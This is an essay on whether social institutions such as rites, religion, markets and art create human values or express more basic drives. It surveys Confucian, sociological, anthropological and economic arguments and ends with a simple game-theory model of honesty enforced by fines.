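# Whether social institutions create human values or express more basic human drives

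## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

People who share a religion, a market, an artistic tradition or a set of rites also tend to share values, and scholars disagree about why. Some hold the origin view, that institutions create values people would not otherwise hold. Others hold the expression view, that human drives produce institutions, which give those drives a form. The two-way view combines these, holding that drives shape institutions, which in turn shape what people come to value. The argument is old. In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) counted Adam Smith, Edmund Burke, Alexis de Tocqueville, Karl Marx, John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek among the writers who celebrated or lamented what markets do to people. He also complained that most writers on the subject match a type of economy to a type of character without explaining how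 one could produce the other.

A weekly fast makes a good test case. In the eighth chapter of the Didache, a manual for early Christian communities, the writer instructs believers to fast on Wednesdays and Fridays (CCEL online text, *Concerning Fasting and Prayer (the Lord’s Prayer)*). Suppose someone who grows up in such a community comes to admire restraint in eating and to think a little less of people who lack it. Where did that admiration come from?

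A defender of the origin view would point out that nobody is born wanting to fast on Wednesdays, and that hunger is a reason not to. Parents and elders imposed the fast, neighbours noticed who kept it, and the child who first obeyed grew into an adult who cared about it. Without the fast, this admiration would not have existed.

In *Moral disciplining*, Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2022) argue instead that cooperation requires people to control their appetite for immediate gratification, because its benefits come in the long run. On their account, people praise temperance and pious observance because such habits seem to train the self-control needed to honour obligations to others. If that is right, the weekly fast expresses a concern about reliable partners that the people who keep it would have had anyway. On the two-way view, each account is true of a different stage. Fasting appealed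 to people who worried about reliability, so they kept it up. Their children grew up with it and came to value abstinence for itself, even where nobody's reliability was at stake.

### The terms

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what is good or worth doing, as distinct from a passing want. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) notes that psychologists separate values in this sense from value in the singular, a quality that people find in an object. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that people have feelings about and rank by importance, and that apply across different actions and situations. Schwartz (2022) lists ten, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. He thinks the ten are probably universal because they help people meet bodily needs, coordinate with others, and support the survival and welfare of groups.

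If Schwartz's list is right, no church ever created tradition or benevolence as a value. Its members could make one of them more important, or attach it to a new object, such as fasting on Fridays. Someone who counts only wholly new standards as created will lean towards the expression view, while someone who counts changed priorities will find creation nearly everywhere. Some of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about what "create" means, and data can't settle that part.

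Economists usually write about preferences rather than values. Bowles defines preferences as reasons for behaviour, meaning the attributes of a person that, together with beliefs and capacities, account for what the person does in a given situation. They include tastes, habits, addictions, moral commitments and the way someone interprets a choice. Every value is a preference in this sense, but some preferences, such as a liking for ice cream, are hardly values.

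A drive is a motive that develops reliably in humans without anyone teaching it, such as hunger, attachment or the wish for status. It is easy to invent drives to order, one for each institution that needs explaining, so the expression view needs some discipline about what qualifies. Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, supplied nine criteria for a fundamental motivation. It should:

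- operate under all but adverse conditions
- have emotional consequences
- direct thinking
- cause ill effects when something thwarts it
- prompt behaviour that aims at satisfying it
- apply to all people
- not derive from another motive
- affect many kinds of behaviour
- have implications beyond psychology, for example in history or economics

Baumeister and Leary's own candidate was the need for a minimum number of lasting, caring relationships. Leary and Gabriel (2022) recount in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* that, for decades before that article, social psychologists had paid more attention to motives within the person, such as self-esteem and consistency. Baumeister and Leary said their claim would be refuted if, for instance, many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation. They conceded that it is hard to show that a need does not derive from another motive.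 They also suspected that the need for power may be driven by the need to belong, which suggests that any list of drives remains unsettled.

A norm is a shared rule about how to act, which people uphold by approval and sanction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), all cultures appear to have norms, but what they require varies. Researchers still dispute whether people acquire norms through an innate, specialised capacity or through general learning. An institution is a durable, socially enforced system of rules and roles, such as a market, a church or a marriage system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* includes norms, roles and rituals among an institution's parts. A rite is a prescribed, repeated action whose form matters beyond any practical effect. In the example, the Friday fast is a rite,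 the rule that members ought to keep it is a norm, and the church, with its offices, calendar and penalties, is the institution.

In *The Nature of Institutions* (1927), the psychologist Floyd Allport argued that it is a mistake to speak of institutions doing things to people, and he called this mistake the "institutional fallacy". He wrote that popes and churchmen controlled people, with the support of obedient worshippers, and that the church itself never did. He held that an institution consists of similar and interlocking habits in many individuals, and that those habits grow out of instinctive needs through learning and invention. One can accept his warning without accepting his theory of where the habits come from. "The church created this value" is then shorthand, and anyone who uses it needs to explain who did what to whom. Bowles made a similar complaint seventy years later, from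 a nearly opposite position.

### When a rule becomes a value

Much of the origin view rests on internalisation, the process by which a rule once followed for reward or fear becomes something a person cares about in itself. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly gives the example of a driver who loves speed but keeps to 55 miles an hour for fear of a ticket. If the limit rises to 80, or she learns that a stretch of road has no police, she speeds up, because her norm is only incentivised. A driver who had internalised the limit would feel motivated to obey it even where there were no police. Kelly also distinguishes internalised norms from rules that a person merely knows, as a scholar knows the norms of ancient Sparta, and from rules that people deliberately adopt for themselves, such as a decision to stop drinking.

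Bowles turned the same idea into a test. An institution can change what people do by changing their incentives and constraints, without changing their preferences. It has changed their preferences only if they carry the new disposition into situations outside the institution. If a believer fasts in her village, where everyone watches, an observer learns little about her preferences. If she moves to a city where nobody knows or cares and still fasts, or still winces at gluttony, she has acquired a value.

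Bowles collected several mechanisms by which a disposition might carry over in this way. People can come to like something merely because it is repeated. They may also generalise from whatever works in their daily tasks. Bowles cites experiments by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke in which subjects worked on different sets of tasks for less than four hours, and their attitudes shifted on apparently unrelated matters, including abstract values about the individual and society. The result makes the mechanism credible, although four hours is far too short to show that a lasting standard has formed. Another mechanism is dissonance reduction, the tendency to bring one's opinions into line with one another and with one's conduct. Leon Festinger, who proposed it, gave the example of a factory worker who is promoted to foreman, starts giving orders and soon adopts the opinions of other foremen.

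Internalised values may still depend on drives. Kelly lays out four accounts of what moves a person to follow an internalised norm. On three of them, the motivation comes from something older than the capacity for norms: emotions such as anger and disgust, a mix of desires and the urge to imitate, or raw feeling. On the fourth, the capacity for norms has a motivating force of its own. Kelly leaves the choice open. If any of the first three is correct, even a value with purely local content gets its motivation from these older sources, roughly as a defender of the two-way view would expect. The formal models of how internalisation could have evolved belong with the evolutionary theories.

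### Cause, content and authority

"Source" can mean three things, and the fast separates them neatly.

One can ask what *caused* people to hold the value. The answer will include parents, elders, neighbours and perhaps a general human interest in self-control.

One can ask instead what gave the value its particular content. The Didache tells believers to fast on Wednesday and Friday because "the hypocrites" fast on the second and fifth days of the week, Monday and Thursday, which the editor's notes identify as the Jewish fast days. A wish to belong to one's own group and stand apart from a rival one might well explain why the days had to differ. But no drive picks out Wednesday in particular, and which days were free depended on when the neighbours already fasted.

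The remaining question is about *authority*, or why anyone should keep the fast. According to the same notes, a later church text, the Apostolic Constitutions, links the two days to the betrayal and the burial of Jesus. That is a reason to observe them, and a believer may find it a good one, but people need not have chosen the days for that reason.

Authority can mean the influence a rule has over people or the reason the rule is worth keeping, and the two are easy to confuse. The sociologist Émile Durkheim, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a system of morals can operate only if the group protects it by its authority. This is a claim about influence, and an observer could check it. More individualist theorists hold that institutions have moral value only so far as they serve needs and desires that individuals already have. Their claim is about what makes a rule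 worth keeping, so both claims can be true.

Nearly all the evidence from surveys, games, infant studies, experiments and archives bears on the cause and content of values. It can show that people acquired a value from markets or from their mothers, and why the value took one form rather than another. Whether they are right to hold it is a separate question. Arguments that try to derive a value's authority from its origin come up later, with the choice of which values to specify.

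### What each view predicts

The three views come apart in four situations.

| Situation | Origin view | Expression view | Two-way view |
|---|---|---|---|
| People gain a new institution | A new value appears, even among people with no earlier leaning towards it, and guides them outside the institution too | People take to it only where it serves a motive they already have; conduct changes and values hardly do | Existing motives decide whether it catches on; values then shift as people live with it |
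| They lose the institution | The value fades, at the latest when those who grew up with it have died | The value survives, and people find or build a substitute | The drive survives and finds an outlet; the particular value weakens over time |
| They start afresh without it | The value is absent, and separate groups develop unrelated ones | Separate groups arrive at similar values and similar institutions | Broad forms recur; details and priorities differ |
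| Children have not yet learned it | No sign of the value before someone teaches or shows it | Early signs, much alike across societies | Early leanings alike, then growing differences as children take on local norms |

The row on loss is the easiest to misread because the two views predict change at different speeds. Allport expected that when conditions change so far that tools and habits stop serving people's needs, "the original instinctive and emotional behavior of man" returns. Baumeister and Leary thought that culture could hardly eradicate the need to belong, and that people who lose one bond can in time replace it with another. So a defender of the expression view should look for substitutes soon after an institution goes. The origin view predicts slower change. Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1992), who studied attitudes in countries leaving communism, recalled the parable of Moses,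 who kept his people in the wilderness until the last of a generation with destructive attitudes had died. If internalisation is real, adults will keep a value for decades after the institution that taught it has collapsed, so their persistence isn't evidence against either view. People born after the collapse provide a better test, though their parents may still pass the value on to them.

The age at which a value appears in children does not establish whether it was taught. Some drives, such as sexual desire, develop reliably but late, so a value that is missing at three may still develop without teaching. Three-year-olds have also been watching adults all their lives, so they may have partly learned the values they already show.

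The two-way view risks fitting any possible evidence. It is useful only if its defenders accept that some results would count against it, such as a new institution that changed no one's values after decades of use, or values that varied between societies without limit or pattern. Most of the writers above already take a middle position. Baumeister and Leary claim only that culture is "at least partly" adapted to the need to belong, and Bowles grants that people inherit some preferences genetically. They disagree about how strong the influence is in each direction, and for which values.

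### Why correlation does not decide it

The most common evidence is that an institution and a value occur together, but this settles little, as attitudes to fair prices show. Many people think it wrong for a seller to charge more just because demand has risen. In May 1990 Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991), in *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets*, asked random samples of people in Moscow and New York the same questions by telephone. The two groups had basically similar attitudes to fairness and income inequality, although a natural guess is that life under markets weakens objections to such price rises. The Soviet respondents were somewhat less willing to treat an exchange of money as a solution to personal problems, and they felt less warmly about business. In 1994 Habibi, in *Popular Attitudes Toward Free Markets in Iran, the Former Soviet Union*, ran the same survey on a random sample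 in Tehran and found that a larger share thought it unfair to raise prices because of demand.

The Tehran survey answers fit three explanations. Perhaps people with little experience of free prices never learned to accept them, so the institution shaped the value. Habibi suggests that anti-market attitudes might instead be a major reason for the recent resistance to market reform, in which case the value was shaping the institution. Or something else may have caused both. Years of shortage, for example, could lead a government to control prices and its citizens to resent anyone who profits from scarcity.

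The similarity between Moscow and New York after seven decades of Soviet central planning is no easier to interpret. It counts against the crudest version of the origin view, which implies that a planned economy should have produced an entirely different sense of fairness. But it doesn't establish the expression view, because both cities also had families, schools and wage labour, and any of these could have taught people the same idea of a fair deal. An opposing influence can also hide an institution's real effect.

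Reverse causation can also arise when people choose institutions that suit the values they already hold. Those who prize self-discipline may join a strict church, and those who dislike haggling may avoid trade, so members and non-members differ before the institution has influenced anyone. Statistical adjustment for age, income or education helps only with differences that were measured. If the two-way view is correct, institutions and values shape each other at the same time, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects, however large it is.

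The best remedy is to study people who did not choose their institution. If a lottery decides who enters a market, or if outsiders draw a border that puts one village under a new church and leaves out its neighbour, people's earlier values cannot explain which group they are in. Such natural experiments are rare, and a researcher who finds one still has to apply Bowles's test by looking at how people behave away from the market or the church, years later if possible. Otherwise the researcher cannot tell a change in values from a change in incentives.

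## Philosophical and anthropological arguments about rites, religion, markets and art

Philosophers argued about the source of values long before surveys existed, often by imagining people whom no institution had yet influenced or restrained. Many of their arguments contain factual claims that researchers can now check, but others rest on faulty reasoning that data can't fix.

### Rites: Mencius and Xunzi

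The Confucian philosopher Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, argued that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, too quickly to be thinking of the parents' gratitude or the neighbours' praise. He left open whether everyone would run to help. He inferred that people have compassion from the start, and he added shame, deference and a sense of right and wrong. Translators often call these the four "sprouts", because he thought that with care they grow into humanity, righteousness, ritual propriety and wisdom. In the version quoted in the notes to the podcast *Episode 9 of This Is the Way*, he says that people who develop their sprouts can care for the whole world, while people who neglect them cannot even serve their own parents.

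Mencius told a similar story about burial. In the earliest times, he supposed, people threw their dead parents into ditches. Later they walked past, saw foxes and flies at the bodies, broke into a sweat and went home for baskets and spades to bury them. In his account the feeling came before the rite, which is close to the view that institutions express more basic human drives.

Xunzi, a Confucian of the century after Mencius, wrote a chapter against him, which Chou reproduces in *Hsün Tzu on Evil* in Wing-tsit Chan's translation. Xunzi argues that people by nature want gain, envy others and enjoy pleasing sights and sounds, and that they end up fighting if they follow these inclinations. A hungry man who lets his elders eat first acts against his feelings through deliberate effort, under the influence of teachers, laws and rites. Xunzi says ancient sages made the rites as a potter makes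 a pot, so the rites were no more part of the sages' nature than the pot is part of the potter's. Buckingham's *Xunzi on Crafting Ourselves* quotes a related comparison with wood, which needs a press frame only if it is crooked.

Xunzi writes that without rulers, rites, laws and punishments, the strong would rob the weak until everyone perished "in an instant". Even if he is right, this thought experiment gives little reason to think that rites create values, though it may show that people need order. Such a fast collapse fits poorly with his claim that rites transform people, because people whose values had really changed would go on deferring to their elders for a while after the punishments stopped. One would expect instant violence if rites and laws had only held people in check.

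Mencius and Xunzi disagreed partly over the word *xing*, usually translated as "nature". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, Mencius used it for the state that a living thing reaches under the right conditions, or for a tendency towards that state, while Xunzi used it for whatever people have from birth. Both thought that anyone can become good, but only with great effort. Mencius told people to look inwards for guidance, whereas Xunzi thought that most people need models from outside.

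Xunzi also gives drives a larger role than his slogan about evil suggests. In the chapter on ritual, which Seiwert introduces in *Xunzi*, he explains that people with unlimited desires fight over the means to satisfy them, and that fighting leads to disorder and then to poverty. The ancient kings hated disorder, so they established rites that shared things out and kept desires and goods in balance. These rites satisfy desires as well as restrain them. His view of sacrifices to the dead is much like Mencius's view of burial. He says that even in cheerful company people are sometimes overcome with longing for someone who has died, and that the feeling stays frustrated without a proper form. He defends the three-year mourning period in the same way, arguing that deep pain heals slowly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he also held that rites must fit distinctions that people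 draw by nature, such as between old and young.

The rites, then, can change what people approve of. According to *Xúnzǐ on Desire*, a post on a blog about Chinese philosophy, Xunzi treats desires as constants of human nature but holds that people seek what they approve of. His main evidence is that people badly want to live but sometimes choose death over doing something they cannot approve of. This comes close to the two-way view, in which rites respond to existing drives and also give the people who practise them new standards.

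Xunzi's account of the origin of rites leaves unexplained why the first sages invented them. He held that sages had the same nature as everyone else, so their motive can't have been superior virtue. It might have been self-interest, since disorder makes sages poor too. That would explain why a sage wanted rules, but not why he or anyone else came to revere them.

Mencius had a different objection to craft analogies. His rival Gaozi compared making people moral to carving cups from willow wood. Mencius asked whether a carver can do that without mutilating the willow, and whether teachers must then mutilate people to make them good. His reply proves nothing, but it suggests a test. If he is right, values that fit a human drive should be easier to teach and need less policing than values that oppose one. Researchers can also test whether small children show concern for others before anyone teaches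 them to. If they do, Mencius is right on that point, but the finding barely weakens Xunzi's position, because feeling alarm when a child is about to fall into a well is very different from letting one's elders eat first.

### Religion: collective excitement and basic needs

The sociologist Émile Durkheim (1911) made the most ambitious case for the origin view in *Jugements de valeur et jugements de réalité*, a lecture to a philosophy congress in Bologna. He started from the difference between liking something and valuing it. Someone who says "I prefer beer to wine" is reporting a fact about themselves, while someone who says "This man has great moral worth" is crediting the man with a quality he would have even if the speaker did not care about it. People offer each other reasons for claims of the second kind.

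To find where this worth comes from, Durkheim eliminated the alternatives:

- It does not lie in the object. An idol is often a lump of stone or wood, soldiers die to save a flag that is only a piece of cloth, and a small square of paper can be worth a fortune to stamp collectors.
- The feelings of the average person cannot supply it, because the average conscience is mediocre and most people care little for art.
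- Usefulness to society fails too, since people rank art, pure speculation and reckless self-sacrifice above the things they need.
- If ideals came from an unchanging divine reality, it would be hard to see why Roman ideals differed from modern ones.

Ideals vary from group to group, so he concluded, by eliminating other explanations, that groups produce them. But the explanations he eliminated don't include the possibility that people everywhere share some dispositions and learn locally what to attach them to. The examples fit that possibility rather well. French and German soldiers die for different flags, but out of much the same loyalty. It would take a further argument to show that values are as arbitrary as symbols like flags.

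Durkheim supplied a mechanism, which Bowles found missing from the work of most writers on markets. Durkheim gave it in the lecture and developed it in *The Elementary Forms of the Religious Life* (1912).

1. Circumstances bring people together more often and more closely than usual.
2. Each person's feelings set off the others', and the excitement builds. People sense a force that they do not recognise as their own, and they forget their private interests.
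3. For a time the ideal seems about to come true.
4. The excitement exhausts everyone, and they go back to ordinary life. What they felt survives as a memory, and the memory becomes an ideal that stands in contrast to everyday life.
5. They attach the ideal to something that all of them can see, such as an emblem or a formula.
6. The ideal would soon wither, so festivals, sermons, plays and ceremonies revive it at intervals, in a weaker form.

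His historical examples include the rise of Christianity, the crowds of students who came to Paris in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, the Reformation, the French Revolution and the socialist movements of the nineteenth century. In the book he relied mostly on other people's reports of Aboriginal Australians. He wrote that for part of the year they hunt and gather in small, scattered groups, and life is dull. Then a clan or part of a tribe gathers for days or months of ceremonies, singing and dancing through the night, and people feel transported into another world. They do not realise that the gathering caused this feeling, so they credit it to the clan's totem, an animal or plant whose carved and painted image they see all around them. He concluded that the totem is the clan's flag.

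Lukes (2012) stresses that Durkheim did not think believers were simply deluded. In Durkheim's theory, rituals generate real forces that command and comfort believers, who are wrong only about where these forces come from.

Evans-Pritchard (1965), in *Theories of Primitive Religion*, thought the theory was circular, because in it rites create the excitement, the excitement creates the beliefs, and the beliefs cause people to perform the rites. He also asked what evidence there was that the Australians were in any special emotional state at their ceremonies. He allowed that heightened emotion might give a rite a deeper meaning for participants, but thought it could hardly explain why the rite exists.

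Durkheim's circular explanation can still work if something starts the loop, and in his scheme people first draw together for some other reason. Evans-Pritchard saw this way out and asked whether merely coming together generates the emotions. If it does, he pointed out, Durkheim has derived a social fact from crowd psychology, which his own rules of method forbade, and has come close to Wilfred Trotter, who explained religion by a herd instinct. For anyone not bound by those rules, this changes how the theory is classified more than it counts against it. The theory becomes a two-way account in which excitable, sociable people supply the drive and the gathering turns it into an ideal.

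Evans-Pritchard also raised factual objections. The clans that Durkheim thought the ceremonies held together were widely scattered and rarely acted together, whereas bands and tribes did. Some peoples have clans without totems, or totems without clans. Among the Nuer of Sudan, whom Evans-Pritchard had studied, the season when people live closest together is not the season for ceremonies. The Nuer case counts against the idea that crowding produces rites, but it leaves open whether rites produce values, which researchers have since tested in experiments on collective ritual.

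The content of religions also poses a problem for the view that gods stand for society. If they do, different kinds of society should have different kinds of gods. The anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown accordingly expected ancestor worship where people organise themselves by lineage. But Evans-Pritchard noted that many African peoples without lineages worship ancestors, that the Bedouin, who have perhaps the most perfect lineage system, are Muslims, and that Christianity and Islam have both spread among peoples with quite different social structures. So whatever effect gatherings have on people, a society's structure does not determine what its members hold sacred.

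Bronisław Malinowski started from the body instead. In *A Scientific Theory of Culture* (1944) he listed seven basic needs and paired each with a cultural response:

| Basic need | Cultural response |
|---|---|
| Metabolism | Commissariat (the supply of food) |
| Reproduction | Kinship |
| Bodily comforts | Shelter |
| Safety | Protection |
| Movement | Activities |
| Growth | Training |
| Health | Hygiene |

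These responses create new needs. People who depend on tools and stores must maintain them, regulate their use and teach the young to handle them, so they develop economies, laws, schools and governments. Religion, magic and art meet further needs, for confidence and a shared outlook. Malinowski's best-known evidence came from the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, where men who fished in the safe inner lagoon used no magic, while those who fished on the dangerous open sea used it extensively. He inferred that magic is a response to anxiety.

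One weakness of Malinowski's account is that many different institutions can meet the same need. Every society must reproduce, but people have done so in marriages with one wife, several wives or several husbands, and have traced descent through fathers or through mothers. The need to reproduce explains why a society has some kinship system, but not why it has that particular one. Malinowski accepted that institutions do not match needs one to one, but the looser the match, the less the table can predict which institutions a society will have.

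Radcliffe-Brown suggested in 1939 that the fishing example might work the other way round, since rites may also give people fears they would otherwise not have. A fisherman who believes that a missed spell will sink his canoe has an extra reason to worry. Both explanations could be right, and fieldwork alone could hardly separate them. One would have to vary either the danger or the rites while keeping the other the same.

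### Markets: Hume, Smith and Polanyi

Trade requires people to leave each other's goods alone and keep their promises. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume asked why anyone would do so and answered that justice is an "artificial" virtue. He argued that an act is virtuous because of its motive, so just acts must have some motive besides the thought that they are just. Otherwise the explanation would be circular.

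Hume could find no motive in untaught human nature for repaying a loan. Self-interest often recommends cheating. Concern for the public is too remote to move most people, and the public has no stake in a loan that nobody else knows about. Kindness to the creditor is no motive when the creditor is a miser or an enemy. Hume concluded that people must have created the motive. Goods are scarce and generosity seldom reaches beyond family and friends, but everyone gains if everyone leaves other people's possessions alone, so people restrain their greed out of self-interest. They settle into rules of property without exchanging promises, as two men rowing a boat fall into a common stroke, and each keeps to the rules because the others do.

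Approval comes later, when people see the harm that injustice does to others, sympathise with the victims and start to condemn it even where their own interests are not at stake. Parents and politicians reinforce this feeling, but Hume denied that politicians could have invented it, because words such as "honourable" and "dishonourable" would have meant nothing to people without natural moral sentiments. This remains one of the best arguments against a pure origin view, because it applies to any account in which teachers instil a value in people who have nothing for it to build on. Hume also fills the gap that Xunzi left by explaining how people could come to respect a rule they adopted out of interest.

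The explanation may not cover everyone. In a later work Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who generally keeps the rules but breaks them whenever he can do so safely. Hume admitted that if such a man felt no reluctance to cheat, it would be hard to convince him by argument. Finding out how many people are like the knave requires experiments with anonymous partners.

Adam Smith traced the division of labour to a propensity to "truck, barter, and exchange one thing for another". In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he wrote that nobody ever saw a dog make a fair exchange of bones with another dog. He thought the propensity probably followed from reason and speech, not from an instinct for trade as readers often assume, but he declined to pursue the question. He also believed that economic life shapes people. He wrote that a philosopher and a street porter are much alike until they are six or eight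 years old, and that their differences come largely from habit, custom and education.

In his lectures on jurisprudence, Smith said that commerce makes people honest and punctual, and that the Dutch kept their word best of all Europeans because they traded most. He attributed this to self-interest, not national character, since a merchant who makes twenty contracts a day loses more from a reputation for cheating than he could gain by cheating on any one of them. By Bowles's test, that is a change in incentives. To show that commerce had changed their values, Smith would have needed evidence that Dutch merchants stayed honest even when word of their conduct could not spread.

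Karl Polanyi, an economic historian, rejected the idea that people have a natural propensity to trade. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he argued that in earlier societies economic life was embedded in kinship, religion and politics. People produced and shared things through reciprocity between kin or partners, redistribution by chiefs and kings, or self-sufficient households. Trade existed but did not organise the economy. His favourite example was the kula, described by Malinowski, in which Trobrianders and their neighbours sail long distances to exchange shell necklaces and armbands. They gain renown from the exchange and do not bargain over the shells. Polanyi argued that the pursuit of gain became the normal motive for work only when governments turned labour, land and money into things for sale. In England he placed the decisive step in 1834, when a new poor law removed relief that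 had supplemented low wages and left the poor to choose between the workhouse and whatever the market would pay.

Polanyi's historical claim was too strong. Letters that Assyrian traders left at Kanesh, in modern Turkey, in the early second millennium BCE are full of prices, debts and profits, so the pursuit of gain is far older than what he meant by market society. But his argument requires only that most people did not organise their lives around gain until an institution made them do so, even if some people had always sought it.

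Polanyi also thought that human beings have much the same natural endowments in every age, and that people in earlier societies acted mainly to protect their social standing. If so, the market may have redirected the wish for status without creating a new motive. People who once gained renown by giving away yams now gain it by earning money. Neither Smith nor Polanyi had the evidence to settle their remaining disagreement, which is about whether people who live by markets come to treat money-making as good in itself, and whether they carry that standard into friendship or politics.

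### Art: Dissanayake and Bourdieu

The followers of Mozi, rivals of the Confucians, condemned music as a waste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Xunzi replied that people cannot help expressing their feelings, and that the sages left them music so they could do so without harm. Durkheim argued that art's value cannot lie in its usefulness, since people prize art above useful things.

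Ellen Dissanayake, an independent scholar who writes on the evolution of art, draws the opposite conclusion. In *What Is Art For?* (1988) and *Homo Aestheticus* (1992), she argues that art has probably helped people to survive, because people everywhere enjoy it and spend so much time and effort on it. She defines art as "making special", which means setting ordinary movements, sounds, objects or surroundings apart by shaping or decorating them. Body paint, song and dance at a ceremony are more typical examples than painting a canvas for a gallery, which is a late and unusual form. She thinks that such ceremonial arts helped groups to unite at times of anxiety. She later found a model for the behaviour in the simplified, repeated and exaggerated sounds and faces that mothers make when they talk to babies.

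The argument from effort and universality is suggestive at best. People may put effort into something because it exploits pleasures that evolved for other reasons, as the psychologist Steven Pinker argued when he compared music to cheesecake. The definition is also broad enough to include a birthday cake or a military parade, which makes universality easy to find. But Dissanayake's theory can be tested. If it is right, children should start to decorate, chant and pretend without lessons, and every society should show some behaviour of this kind.

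In *Distinction* (1979), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu asked why people differ in what they find beautiful. He drew on surveys of 1,217 people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town in the 1960s. The questions ranged from favourite singers and pieces of music to whether a cabbage or a car crash could make a beautiful photograph. Preferences closely followed schooling and family background. When shown a photograph of an old woman's gnarled hands, manual workers tended to remark on how hard she must have worked, while educated Parisians were more likely to see a symbol of toil or recall a painting or a novel. Bourdieu concluded that people learn to judge form apart from subject through upbringing and education, then mistake this for natural good taste and use it to look down on others.

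Bourdieu's surveys show that taste and class are closely linked, but they cannot show how much of the link schools cause. Children who already care for music may stay longer at school, and parents pass on both money and habits. The specific tastes are better evidence for his view that institutions shape taste. No basic drive explains a preference for Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* over *The Blue Danube*, and educated people have often changed their minds about what is vulgar.

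Dissanayake's and Bourdieu's accounts are largely compatible. She explains why people everywhere elaborate things, while he explains why a Parisian professor and a provincial shopkeeper admire different results. Bourdieu's account also depends on a drive, because it makes sense only if people care about their standing. The two would disagree about the limits of training. If taste is entirely a product of training, a society could teach its members to find anything beautiful, whereas Dissanayake's view implies that some patterns would always be hard to learn to love.

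### Instincts and present purposes

In the early twentieth century many social scientists listed the basic drives they believed institutions express. William McDougall's *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908) named instincts such as flight, pugnacity, curiosity and self-assertion, linked most of them to an emotion, and used them to explain war, religion and the accumulation of property. A defender of this approach could argue that without a steady impulse behind each institution, social life would change so much from one age to the next that people could no longer understand one another.

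The American sociologist Luther Lee Bernard, in *Instinct* (1924), complained that such writers proposed an instinct to explain almost every institution. They derived war from combativeness and the state from fear and gregariousness. If the only evidence for an instinct of combativeness is that people fight wars, the instinct merely renames war without explaining it. Bernard added that people used the same method to defend opposite policies. Some appealed to a maternal instinct to keep women at home, while others appealed to a polygamous instinct to attack marriage. Similarly, Edvard Westermarck inferred a natural aversion to incest from the taboo against it, while James Frazer and Sigmund Freud inferred a desire for it. Bernard suspected that the writers usually chose instincts to fit convictions they already held.

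He also offered another explanation for institutions that appear everywhere. The conditions of human life are fairly constant, so people in different places may keep arriving at families and property because such arrangements work. This weakens every argument from universality, including Dissanayake's. It does not weaken the case for drives supported by independent evidence, such as the need to belong if it meets Baumeister and Leary's criteria.

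Bernard accepted that institutions began as efforts to satisfy bodily impulses, but he thought they had since outgrown those impulses. Commerce may have started with the need for food, but bankers now pile up money while other people go hungry. Friedrich Nietzsche had made the general point in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). He wrote that a custom's present purpose can be completely different from its origin, because those who gain control of the custom keep reinterpreting it. His example was punishment, whose procedure stays fairly stable while people use it to deter, to compensate a victim, to remove a danger or to enjoy an enemy's humiliation. The early Christian fast days, which later acquired a second justification, are a smaller example if the Didache preserves the original reason for them.

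Both camps often infer an institution's origin from its present function, or its function from its origin, and Nietzsche's point rules out both inferences. Malinowski could not show that magic arose from anxiety merely by showing that it now calms fishermen. Nor could Durkheim learn the purpose of religion in Paris from its supposed beginnings in Australia. Even if markets began in a taste for barter, people who grew up with markets might have learned from them to value things that no early barterer cared about.

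Several of the arguments survive these objections, but in reduced form. Hume's argument that teaching is not all-powerful still holds. Durkheim's point that an object's properties do not determine its worth also holds, as long as it is limited to symbols and not extended to values. Malinowski's needs explain why people have certain broad kinds of institutions, but little else. The boldest claims on both sides depend on facts that none of these writers had: what very young children do before anyone teaches them, whether trade changes how people treat strangers who can never find them out, and whether any of a ceremony's effect lasts after the excitement wears off.

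## Evolutionary theories of how drives and institutions shape each other

David Hume thought that people keep to the rules of property because others do, much as two rowers fall into a common stroke. Evolutionary theorists have built models on the same idea. They state what each person gains by following a rule, then work out whether the rule will last. Some start from whole populations and ask which rules survive, while others start from individual minds and ask which rules people find appealing. Nearly all accept some form of the view that drives and institutions shape each other, but they disagree about which influence is stronger and how far people understand the institutions they are building.

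### Institutions as stable equilibria

*Gene–culture coevolution and the evolution of social institutions* treats an institution as one of several stable equilibria that a population might have reached. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by being the only one to change their behavior. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium, and everyone driving on the right is another. On this account, people seldom design institutions consciously, and institutions often, but not always, benefit the group.

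A small model of honesty in trade shows how this works. People meet in random pairs, and each either deals honestly or cheats. They earn the following:

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Honest trader earns | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat earns | 5 | 1 |

Let *q* be the share of people who are honest. An honest trader earns 3*q* on average. A cheat earns 5*q* from honest partners and 1 × (1 − *q*) from other cheats, for a total of 1 + 4*q*. Cheats always earn more, so if people drift towards whatever earns more, everyone ends up cheating and earning 1 when they could have earned 3.

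Now suppose the community fines cheats. Honest people report cheating and cheats keep quiet, so a cheat's expected fine, *Fq*, rises with the share of honest people. A cheat now earns 1 + (4 − *F*)*q*. If *F* is 5, this is 1 − *q*, and honesty pays when 3*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 0.25. Honesty therefore spreads to everyone if more than a quarter of the people are honest. If fewer are, cheating spreads until no honest people are left to report it.

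Two communities with the same drives, temptations and law can therefore end up in opposite states because they started on different sides of the threshold. This is a problem for a strong expression view, since knowing what people want would not be enough to predict how they live. It does not support the origin view either, because so far nobody in the model has acquired a value, and the honest traders may be honest only because they fear the fine.

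The model also makes enforcement look easier than it is. Reporting a cheat takes time and may invite revenge, so each honest person would rather leave it to someone else. If enough of them do, cheats are no longer fined and people stop being honest. Any theory that explains cooperation by punishment also has to explain why people bother to punish.

### How institutions may have changed human drives

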